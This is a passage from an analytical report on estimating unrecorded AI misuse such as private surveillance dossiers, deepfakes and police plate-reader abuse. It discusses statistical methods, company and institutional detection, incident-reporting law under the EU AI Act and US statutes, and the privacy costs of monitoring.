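Private misuse is a worse problem for this method, because the overlap between two lists cannot account for events that had no chance of reaching either one. If the example also included 1,000 dossiers that people wrote with open-weight models on their own computers and never showed anyone, neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 200 when the true total was 1,200. A third list that depended on the same newspapers or company logs would miss them too.

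The method also fails when an event's chance of being recorded is tiny but not zero. In the earlier invented example, three out of 10,000 private misuses a year reached the database. Two independent lists that each recorded three a year would share an event about once in a thousand years, and when they share none, the formula divides by zero.

Police misuse of licence-plate readers may be one of the better candidates for estimating missed cases, because victims' complaints and internal audits identify officers in different ways. But an officer who looks up his former wife a thousand times is more likely than one who does it twice to both alarm her and be flagged by an audit. A complaint can also prompt the audit. Both effects would make the estimate too low.

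### A demonstration from the Mediterranean

Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, apply a more flexible version of the method to migrants who died or went missing while crossing the central Mediterranean to Europe. Their data come from the UN migration agency's Missing Migrants Project, which records 1,562 deadly incidents on this route from 2014 to 2025, with 25,712 people dead or missing.

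The database names the sources for each incident. Zens and Sigman sorted these into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. The lists were not independent, since journalists use government press releases. Their model therefore divides incidents into hidden groups, each with its own typical death toll and its own chance of appearing on each list. The model treats the lists as independent within a group, but they can still be related across the whole dataset because incidents in some groups are easier to notice.

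The model estimates, with 95% probability, that the true number of incidents is between 2,170 and 2,952 and the number of deaths between 31,922 and 41,413. The database would then contain 53% to 72% of the incidents and 62% to 81% of the deaths. It has a larger share of the deaths because it misses small incidents more often. The chance of being recorded is slightly above 60% for an incident with few deaths and about 75% for a large one.

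These intervals depend on assumptions that nobody can test. Zens and Sigman tried three, four and five lists, several ways of dividing the years and 243 settings for the model's starting assumptions. Most results stayed close to the main estimate, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one of those choices. But all the variants use the same database. If media outlets repeat other sources more than the hidden groups can explain, every estimate will be too low.

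One team also handled all four lists. If its members stopped noting sources once they had confirmed an incident, some real overlaps are missing. Zens and Sigman argue that this would tend to make their estimate of hidden incidents conservative. In the simple two-list formula, however, missing overlaps raise the estimate. If 6 of the 12 shared events in the earlier example each lost one of their two labels, three from each list, the estimate would rise from 200 to about 350. Their model is more complicated, but the direction of this error seems less certain than they suggest.

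Deaths at sea are also much easier to discover than surveillance dossiers. Survivors talk, bodies wash ashore, and relatives ask about missing people, so most shipwrecks have some chance of appearing on at least one list. An analyst who applied the same model to AI-assisted surveillance would also get an interval. It might look just as precise, but it would cover only the kinds of surveillance that sometimes come to light.

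### Adjusting for exposure

Another approach starts with the number of people or uses that could have involved the harm. Suppose an audit of one chatbot service finds that two users in every 10,000 compile files on former partners. If the same rate holds across similar services with 50 million users in total, about 10,000 people are doing this. If the rate elsewhere is half or double the audited one, the number is closer to 5,000 or 20,000. The earlier estimate of mishandled chatbot conversations about self-harm used this method.

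Analysts can also divide recorded incidents by exposure to see whether each use is becoming more dangerous. This works fairly well for self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that their crashes in the United States fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, although the number of crashes nearly doubled. Even for these cars, the researchers had to piece together the mileage from industry estimates and Waymo's announcements.

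Abraham and colleagues tried to do the same for deepfakes in their public-health model of AI incidents. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so they used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a stand-in. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The researchers added up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use. To allow for publicity, they used Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, in this case "deepfake". The model has roughly this form:

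*expected incidents = tool availability × time trend × effect of public attention*

Abraham and colleagues compared this expectation with 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. From March 2022, incidents persistently exceeded it, about a year before the raw count surged. The researchers interpret this as a lasting rise in risk that was not visible in the raw numbers. The date is uncertain, because the database averaged fewer than one deepfake incident a month in 2022, and the jump moved to January 2023 when the researchers divided the same series more finely.

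The result can also depend on the choice of stand-in. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, more than in any earlier phase, but the adjusted risk was back near its long-run average because the star index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the index had grown faster than the incidents. A typical increase in searches, a measure of public attention, was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

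The two stand-ins work poorly for private misuse. A star on a face-swapping project suggests an interest in swapping faces, but someone who compiles dossiers can use a general chatbot or open-weight model, and a secret police officer downloads the same model file that a translator does. Counting downloads would measure the model's overall popularity, and spies presumably account for a tiny, unknown share of them. Google Trends can help correct for people who see a deepfake but report it only when deepfakes are in the news. It can't correct for a dossier that no potential reporter has seen.

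Adjusting for use also doesn't correct for the probability that a case becomes known. A lower rate, like the fall in incidents per unit of use that Trout and colleagues found, may only mean that a smaller share of cases became known. Plate readers are again a partial exception, because Flock's user numbers provide a real denominator and its logs record the searches, though someone has to read them.

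### When to give no estimate

Mengesha and colleagues use direct measurements where these exist, then combinations of indirect figures, then expert judgement. They give no estimate if the experts can't agree or if the top of the plausible range is still more than 100 times the bottom. By this rule, an analyst should give no estimate for the share of surveillance in the first example, since 90.2% is 451 times 0.2%.

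The researchers could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms as becoming more harmful or only more common, because that required knowing the number of attempts, including failed ones. Attackers don't announce their attempts, and firms have little reason to publicise the ones they stopped.

The researchers could not get a clear estimate for deepfake investment scams either. They found 21 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, and a language model estimated from those entries that there were between 23 and 970,166 victims. A few entries that each cover many people can produce a range that wide. The researchers thought that victims and attempts were probably both increasing, but could not tell which was growing faster.

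They also declined to give an estimate for wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial-recognition match, which are usually failures rather than misuse. Their firmest figures were a handful of documented arrests a year and about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over roughly five years. These figures are four orders of magnitude apart, and the search count excludes local police, who run most searches.

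The rule prevents false precision, but people can misread the result. A dashboard that showed only the harms its makers could classify would omit a good deal of deliberate misuse, and an official might conclude from the gap that there was nothing to worry about. Mengesha and colleagues treat "unclassifiable" as a finding that can help governments decide where to collect data. The dashboard should therefore show it alongside the classified harms.

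A wide range can also be enough to make a decision. If between 10 and 2,000 people a year lose $50 each to a scam, the range is too wide for the rule, but the total loss is at most $100,000. If between one and 200 groups a year are seriously attempting to make a biological weapon, the range is equally wide, but even one group would be reason to act.

### What a count of zero rules out

Sometimes the recorded number of a severe misuse is zero. Whether this is reassuring depends on the chance that someone would have seen a case. As with the news search that found no surveillance, seeing none rules out only an expected count above about three sightings, since e^(−3) is 5%. If observers see each event independently with probability *p*, the 95% upper limit on the events themselves is larger:

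*upper limit on the expected number of events ≈ 3 ÷ p*

| Chance that an event is seen | Upper limit after seeing none |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 60 |
| 0.0003 | 10,000 |

Suppose there is no recorded case of AI helping anyone carry out a mass poisoning. If there are no recorded mass poisonings of any kind, the claim that AI has never helped with one is fairly strong. Mass poisonings are hard to overlook, so at *p* = 0.9 the limit is 3.3, and it covers poisonings with or without AI. If there have been poisonings but investigators seldom searched the poisoners' chatbot accounts, the chance of spotting AI's role might be 0.05, and the limit is 60. The chance may be far smaller still for people who asked a chatbot how to poison a town and then gave up, in which case we can infer almost nothing about their number from the lack of recorded cases.

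Using the average chance of being seen can give the wrong limit. Suppose half of the events have a 0.9 chance of being seen and the other half, which take place entirely on private computers, have none. The average is 0.45, which would give a limit of about 6.7, but the hidden half could be ten times larger without producing a single sighting.

Several years without a case are better evidence than one, but only if conditions stay the same. With *p* = 0.9, five such years lower the limit to about 0.7 events a year. Models have become much more capable over the last five years, though, so the early years are weak evidence of what people can do with them now.

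Abraham and colleagues call the first phase in their model "No Evidenced Occurrence" and stress that it means an absence of evidence. Their self-driving data show why this warning matters, since 46 months fall in this phase according to the AI Incident Database, but none of them do according to California's compulsory collision reports.

### Insurance premiums

An insurer that sets its prices from public incidents will charge too little to cover the losses that stay hidden. Suppose it covers 10,000 firms and finds 20 AI-related losses a year, averaging $100,000 each. It would estimate an annual cost of $200 per firm. If its data include only one loss in five, the true cost is $1,000 per firm.

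Insurers eventually discover such mistakes when firms file claims, but Trout and colleagues doubt this will happen fast enough for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no supervision. The length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, so last year's claims may involve agents very different from today's. Most of the risk also falls under what insurers call silent coverage, in which older cyber and liability policies cover AI losses without naming or pricing them. Firms claiming under these policies presumably have little reason to mention AI, so insurers may be unable to count their AI losses even after paying for them.

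Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database that combines public cases with policyholders' records, which would add losses the press never reported. They also suggest using performance test results when setting prices, because a test can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. Tests are less useful for misuse, because they can show that a system will write a dossier when asked but not how many customers will ask.

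Better data would still leave out harm that costs the policyholder nothing. An exile who doesn't know that a company's software has profiled her can't sue the company, so its insurer never pays a claim. The premium could accurately reflect the insurer's risk and still give the company no reason to stop. Insurance can discourage carelessness by making it expensive, as Trout and colleagues hope, but only when someone seeks compensation for the harm.

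### Company disclosures

Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* tests how well these disclosures match recorded harm by comparing 9,001 incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. In half of these cases, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk either before or after. Companies failed to disclose the risk in a third of system failures, but in 62 of the 64 incidents of disinformation or surveillance.

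Many misuse cases were excluded before that comparison. Misuse makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, partly because no AI company is named in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse cases. The press has to report a surveillance dossier and connect it with a listed company before the study can test whether that company warned anyone.

The true share of undisclosed harm is therefore probably higher than half. If these companies had ten times as many disinformation and surveillance incidents than are recorded, and disclosed them just as rarely, the share would rise from 50% to about 61%. The tenfold figure is a guess, and adding more system failures would lower the share.

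A company that doesn't disclose a risk hasn't necessarily broken the law, because the rules exist to protect investors, and a harm that falls on dissidents may cost investors nothing. This is the study's argument for also requiring companies to disclose risks to other people.

The filings can't fill the gaps in the databases either, because they mostly track public discussion of AI. The study found 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a type of risk. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type involving the company itself. Of the same 972 cases, 94% date from 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share of companies in the sample disclosing the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons rose from a single company at the end of 2022 to 45% by the third quarter of 2026. This increase mostly reflects growing worry among company lawyers, so it is a poor measure of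 attacks.

### Research priorities

Mengesha and colleagues interviewed or received written answers from 42 people who work on AI risk in government, business, research and civil society. Across these fields, people described relying on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches to keep up with AI harms. They wanted trend data partly to justify spending and to make advocacy more persuasive. If the trends come from the same news stories, spending will tend to go to harms that already get attention. Deepfake researchers' long focus on public figures may be an example.

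The public-health model could reinforce this. Abraham and colleagues suggest that governments use its phases to allocate scarce resources. Harms with few or no recorded cases might need only passive monitoring, while fast-growing ones would get investigators. This is sensible for visible harms. But passive monitoring is unlikely to find cases of a private misuse, so one with no recorded cases would stay in the lowest phase and keep its low priority. The definition of that phase includes the warning about absence of evidence, but the suggested policy doesn't take it into account.

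Setting aside part of a research budget for random audits, or for kinds of misuse that the sources are unlikely to capture, would reduce the problem. It would also waste some money, since a few of those misuses will turn out to be as rare as they look.

### When a small count means a small problem

A count can be low because few incidents happened. Few people want to compile dossiers on bishops, fewer want to poison a town, and most people who ask a chatbot an alarming question probably never act on it. Records can also be more complete than a sceptic expects. Zens and Sigman estimate that the Missing Migrants Project captured more than half of the deadly incidents on a stretch of open sea, so an analyst who assumed that every database misses 99% of events would have greatly overestimated how many were missing from that one.

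This reply is stronger if there is evidence that the source would have found more cases had they existed. One way to get such evidence is to test the inclusion probability directly. Suppose a company's investigators send 20 realistic requests for dossiers through its service without telling the reviewers, and the reviewers catch 18. That suggests a detection rate of 90%, though with only 20 tests the true rate could be around 70%. If the reviewers have found no real cases, the upper limit is 3.3 at a 90% detection rate and 4.3 at 70%. The uncertainty about the detection rate therefore makes little difference to the limit, provided that real spies are no better at disguising their requests than the testers were.

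If investigators double their effort and find almost nothing new, they have probably found most of what they can find. But when people searched harder for police misuse of plate readers, they quickly found more cases. Agreement between sources also helps if they collect their data in different ways. If a victim survey and a random audit of search logs both found little stalking, that would be more convincing than agreement among three databases built from the same newspapers.

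Even when there is good evidence that a misuse is rare, a large population can contain many cases. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen accounts, would recognise nine out of ten dossier writers, and find none. They can be 95% confident that no more than about one account in 3,000 belongs to a dossier writer. On a service with 100 million accounts, there could still be about 33,000 such accounts. A single office can profile thousands of people a month.

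## Detection that could cover the hidden misuses

A random check of accounts can put an upper limit on how common a misuse is, even if no newspaper has reported it, but only if the AI company allows the check. Police departments likewise control access to their own search logs, and an exile may be the only person who can connect a dossier with the threats that followed. Each of these record holders could reveal some private misuse with modest effort, but nobody has a record of all of it.

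### Counts from AI companies

Every quarter, AI companies could publish the number of accounts they confirmed in each category of misuse, along with their most notable cases. To make the quarters comparable, they would have to keep the same definitions and report how much work went into the search. If a company doubles the team that looks for surveillance misuse and finds twice as many accounts, the increase may come from the larger team rather than from more misuse.

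A random sample of accounts, searched in the same way every year, would give a more reliable trend than investigators' leads. Suppose one account in 100,000 compiles dossiers. Detecting a doubling four times out of five would require a sample of about 2.3 million accounts, which would contain about 23 that compile dossiers, or 46 if the misuse doubled. Anthropic's Clio tool cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, so running it on that sample would cost about $56,000 at 50 conversations per account. If it flagged one account in 1,000, reviewers would have to read 2,300 accounts, which would take one person about eight months at half an hour each.

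This is a small expense for a large AI company. The sample would still miss users whose requests look innocent. Reviewers should also record how many people each account profiled.

Companies have an interest in how these numbers look, and outsiders can rarely check them. After Anthropic described an earlier AI-assisted attack, The Express Tribune pointed out that the company had not released the technical data others would need to confirm its findings. After a hacking case, a company can at least publish details of the attackers' servers. When someone uses AI to compile a dossier, the evidence is the conversation itself, which is harder to publish because it is full of private facts about the target.

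A few auditors, bound to confidentiality, could reread a random sample of confirmed cases, dismissed flags and unflagged accounts, and publish the error rates. They would need to see the text of the conversations, which the outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot did not. They still couldn't check conversations the company had already deleted.

Anthropic says it shares intelligence about misuse with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". If companies did this routinely, they could identify operators who split a job between several chatbots, each of which receives only a harmless part. They could also estimate how many operators they had all missed from the overlap between their lists, using capture-recapture, a method for estimating the number of fish in a lake. Each company would have to finish its own search before comparing lists, because overlap created by a rival's tip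 can't be used to estimate missed cases. If companies shared this information, a user wrongly banned by one could lose access to all of them.

### The Citizen Lab proposals

Pundyk and colleagues, the Citizen Lab researchers who analysed Anthropic's surveillance cases, want AI companies to track transnational repression separately from domestic spying and propaganda. In *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, they base this on the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, which call on companies to address harm they are involved in. They propose measures for disclosure and notice, detection and refusal, and preserving evidence.

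The researchers want companies to standardise their disclosures, so that outsiders can compare companies, and to notify the people targeted. Google and Apple already warn their own users about state-backed attacks. An AI company often can't warn the target of a dossier, because that person may never have used its chatbot. They therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats that those communities understand.

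Notifying targets could also improve the evidence. A company's logs usually end with the dossier, but a target who has been warned can connect it to a later phone call or visit to a relative and report both. However, in earlier interviews, the researchers found that digital threats lead people to censor themselves and withdraw from activism, and a vague warning to an entire diaspora could have the same effect. A warning sent before the company has finished investigating could also alert the operators.

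The researchers suggest looking for accounts that combine monitoring social media, locating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their political leanings, instead of searching for obvious words such as "dissident". If each activity appeared in 1% of accounts and innocent users combined them only by coincidence, one account in 100 million would show all four. In practice the activities go together, since a political consultancy might do several of them and a human rights group investigating spies might do them all. If one account in 20,000 shows all four, a service with 100 million accounts would have 5,000 to review. That is manageable, but the search would miss an office that gives each task to a different account.

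The third proposal is to preserve detailed records of each case, including evidence of who was responsible. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese version of the same account, explains that digital repression has sometimes escalated to physical harm and led to lawsuits and criminal investigations. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* warns that governments can deny responsibility by claiming an AI agent acted on its own or somebody manipulated it with hidden instructions. A record of what the operator typed would make that harder to claim. The researchers acknowledge that local law determines what a company may keep, and that this is still in dispute.

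The anoni.net community, which wrote both accounts, had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI as of 8 November 2026. Standardised disclosure is probably the most useful proposal for measuring misuse, because the others reveal more about each case but don't produce a count.

### Logs and registers at institutions

Legislators could require every police department, ministry or employer that uses surveillance software to log each search with the user's name and a case number. An auditor can check the case number against the case file. A typed reason is less useful, because officers have shown that they can enter "investigation" for any search.

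A random sample of all searches works well for estimating the share that are improper, but sampling each officer's searches is better for finding the officers responsible. Suppose auditors check ten searches for each of a department's 1,000 officers. At ten minutes per search, this takes about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. If one in 20 of an officer's searches is improper, one audit has a 40% chance of including at least one improper search, and three audits have a 79% chance. The auditors could still blame the wrong person if the officer used a colleague's login.

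The EU AI Act will eventually require high-risk systems to log events automatically and require the institutions using them to keep those logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for detecting stalking, since some officers have tracked the same person for years.

Audits work best against employees who break their employer's rules. When the institution orders the surveillance, its log shows officers following orders. A court or parliamentary committee with access to the log could still object, but governments that compile dossiers on exiles are unlikely to allow that access. The Malian platform writes dossiers without checking for a warrant, so even a perfect log might contain no warrants to examine.

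A public register of surveillance systems would be cheaper than an audit. It could list each system's purpose, supplier and number of users. Journalists would then know which agencies to ask for logs, and researchers could compare known misuses with the number of systems and users, though the register wouldn't expose a particular dossier. The EU is building a database of high-risk AI systems, but the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* says that recent amendments reduce what companies must enter in it. Under the AI Act, systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see, so the database will be least useful to outsiders for studying the systems that governments use to watch people.

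### Reports from victims and insiders

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC offered people any incentive to report incidents. They also found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. They suggest that fear of privacy breaches also deters reports. That fear is reasonable for someone whose report would have to describe nude pictures of herself or her contacts in a banned movement.

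Aviation shows what confidential reporting can achieve. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. The paper cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the agency's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. A similar system for AI might give bank clerks, content moderators, teachers and employees of surveillance companies separate channels, because each group sees different kinds of misuse.

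Reporting of AI misuse would never reach the 91% achieved for bird strikes. A bird strike leaves a mark on the aircraft and the pilot has little to hide, whereas a stalker has every reason to keep quiet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also warns that few systems can both teach safety lessons and punish wrongdoing, because people stop reporting when they expect a fine. For deliberate misuse, the useful reports will come from people around the offender, who need protection from retaliation more than immunity from punishment.

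Whistleblower channels could reveal cases that no victim knows about, for example if an engineer realises that a customer is using her company's software to profile journalists. A single insider can expose an operation, as a schoolboy did in Almendralejo. Somebody would have to verify the accusations, since a resentful colleague could make false ones anonymously. The number of reports would depend on how safe people feel and how well known the channel is, so a rise might not mean that misuse had increased.

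Repeated surveys would better track trends in misuses that victims notice. In the Australian survey of adolescents, about 1.7% of respondents reported AI-related sharing of sexual images. A second survey of the same size could probably detect a doubling. To detect a 50% increase, to about 2.5%, researchers would need roughly 4,500 respondents in each survey. At the Australian response rate, they would have to send more than 90,000 invitations per survey. They would also have to keep the questions and recruitment method the same, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months.

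### Models that run on private computers

An open-weight model leaves no company log because it runs entirely on the user's own machine and needs no network connection. The developer may know how many people downloaded the model but never receives their prompts. Adding a logging feature wouldn't help much, because users control the software and can remove the feature.

Data collection can provide some indirect evidence. Compiling a dossier requires data, and a social network can notice when fake accounts collect hundreds of thousands of posts. This shows that somebody is gathering data, but not that they will use a language model to analyze it. This kind of detection also misses a ministry that already has its citizens' phone records.

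Payment records can reveal that someone rented computing power, bought stolen data or hired a surveillance company. The company that rents out the computers knows who is paying but often doesn't know which model they are running. A man who runs a model on a gaming computer he already owns to profile his former wife leaves no such record.

Seized devices provide the most direct evidence, since they may contain the model, the prompts and the results. Examiners could record whether each device they search contained a local model and whether the owner had used it in the crime. If the share of owners who had done so rose from 15% to 30% among devices seized for abuse imagery, that would show a real change among people who get caught, provided the police hadn't changed whom they pursued. Recording this would take minutes, although a thorough search for prompts takes much longer. The records wouldn't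 cover intelligence offices, whose computers the police don't seize.

Hosted chatbots can also keep records of how someone built a system that now runs offline. The Malian platform is known only because its designer used Claude, so watching for people who build surveillance tools may reveal more than watching for people who run them.

### What the law requires now

Two articles of the EU AI Act require companies to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues complain that this definition excludes many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

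Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their makers must report relevant information to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", a duty quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Since July 2026 the AI Office has also had new powers to demand information from the makers and to fine them, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

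Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as certain AI tools for policing and hiring. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act, postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Council of the EU, 2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so presumably nothing has to be reported under Article 73 before then. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by December 2027 come under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The police could therefore use an existing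 profiling product for several more years before the rules apply to it.

California's SB 53 applies to a few companies that develop the most advanced models, as will New York's RAISE Act from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues say that both laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California's threshold for misuse is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

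Suppose a foreign intelligence office uses a hosted chatbot to compile a dossier on a member of the European Parliament. The office has probably broken EU data-protection law, so the AI company arguably has to report it under Article 55 once it finds out. If the target is a church leader in Taiwan, EU law probably doesn't protect him, so no report would be due. Article 73 wouldn't apply in either case, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security, which exempts much of what an intelligence agency inside the EU might do.

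If a user asks the chatbot how to carry out a shooting but gives up the idea, nobody is harmed and none of the four provisions requires a report. If he kills someone in the EU and the company learns that its model helped him, Article 55 probably requires one. A shooting on the scale of Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker killed eight people, would fall below California's threshold.

| Law | Applies now? | Report due for a surveillance dossier? | Report due for private advice on violence? | Must anyone publish the report? |
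|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Arguably, if it breaches EU law | Only if serious harm follows | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice, from December 2027 | Only if a high-risk system produced it, such as police profiling software | Not for a general chatbot | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | Only if the harm is catastrophic | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 2027 | No | Only if the harm is catastrophic | No |

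Even where a report is required, the public will not normally see it. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine or publish the reports, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes made by the amendments, none of which would alter this. California must produce an annual summary with anonymised totals from 2027, but catastrophic incidents should be so rare that the summary will reveal little about everyday misuse. When a model runs on a private computer, even a developer with a duty to report has no usage records to draw on.

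The same amendments may do more to reveal private abuse imagery. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material, unless the maker has adequate safeguards. These safeguards must also correct "observed or reported misuse", so a company that wants to rely on them has a reason to receive complaints and record how it responded. But the amendments don't require it to publish the number of complaints.

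### The privacy objection

Monitoring private conversations for misuse is a form of surveillance. Software that looks for a man profiling his former wife also has to read the conversations of people asking about their divorces, illnesses and religious doubts. Most of the people it flags for a rare misuse will be innocent. In the earlier hypothetical example of a very rare behaviour, only nine of 1,009 flags were correct, so reviewers would read the private conversations of 1,000 innocent people to find nine real cases.

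Users who know that a stranger may read their questions will also ask fewer of them. This would particularly harm people with good reason to be afraid, such as a teenager who is being abused or an exile who needs a letter translated. Wary offenders can switch to a model on their own computer, so the company would mostly be monitoring innocent users.

A system built to find spies can also be used to find the people they target. A government could use a detector that recognises political organising to compile a list of organisers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that China has required AI services to report "illegal content" to the government since 2023. In a country where criticising the ruling party can be illegal, such a requirement produces the same kind of dossiers on critics that other proposals are meant to expose. Even in a democracy, a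 later government could change what the detectors look for, and someone could steal the records or obtain them through a court order.

AI companies already scan conversations to enforce their rules, and they could publish counts of what they find without reading any more conversations. But to estimate how many cases they missed, they would have to read conversations that gave no cause for suspicion.

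Aggregation reduces the harm to privacy, since tools such as Clio release only group totals. A user whose conversation is counted in a total without anyone reading it loses much less privacy than one whose conversation a reviewer reads. Critics can fairly object that Anthropic turns off some of the safeguards when it searches for rule-breaking, so the protection depends on how the tool is configured.

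Sampling limits how many people the search affects. On a service with 100 million accounts, the sample of 2.3 million described earlier would expose about one account in 43 to software and one in 43,000 to a human reader. To keep this research separate from policing, a company could promise not to punish anyone on the basis of the sample unless a life was in danger. That would make the sample more acceptable to innocent users, but a reviewer who came across a stalker might have to leave his account open, which many people would find intolerable.

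Deleting stored conversations after a set time reduces the damage from leaks and later policy changes, but it conflicts with Pundyk and colleagues' wish to preserve evidence. A company could delete most conversations after a few weeks, seal the records of confirmed cases and release them only under a court order. Dossiers that nobody had noticed by then would still be lost as evidence.

All these limits depend on the company keeping its word, which is why there is a case for independent oversight. An outside body could approve the categories of misuse being monitored, inspect what reviewers read and publish how many innocent users had their conversations opened. It would need to be independent of both the company and the security services. Where no such body can exist, the objection is probably decisive, because the government most able to misuse the monitoring would also control it.

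With these limits, there is a strong case for publishing existing counts and a reasonable one for taking a small random sample. The objection is still decisive against proposals to search every conversation for every kind of misuse and keep the results indefinitely.

The privacy objection to monitoring is weaker for police search logs, because the people being monitored are officials using public powers. But a log can also expose the people police searched for, since it may link a driver's number plate to the time and place of a police inquiry. Agencies can remove plate numbers from the public version and let drivers see the searches for their own cars after proving ownership.
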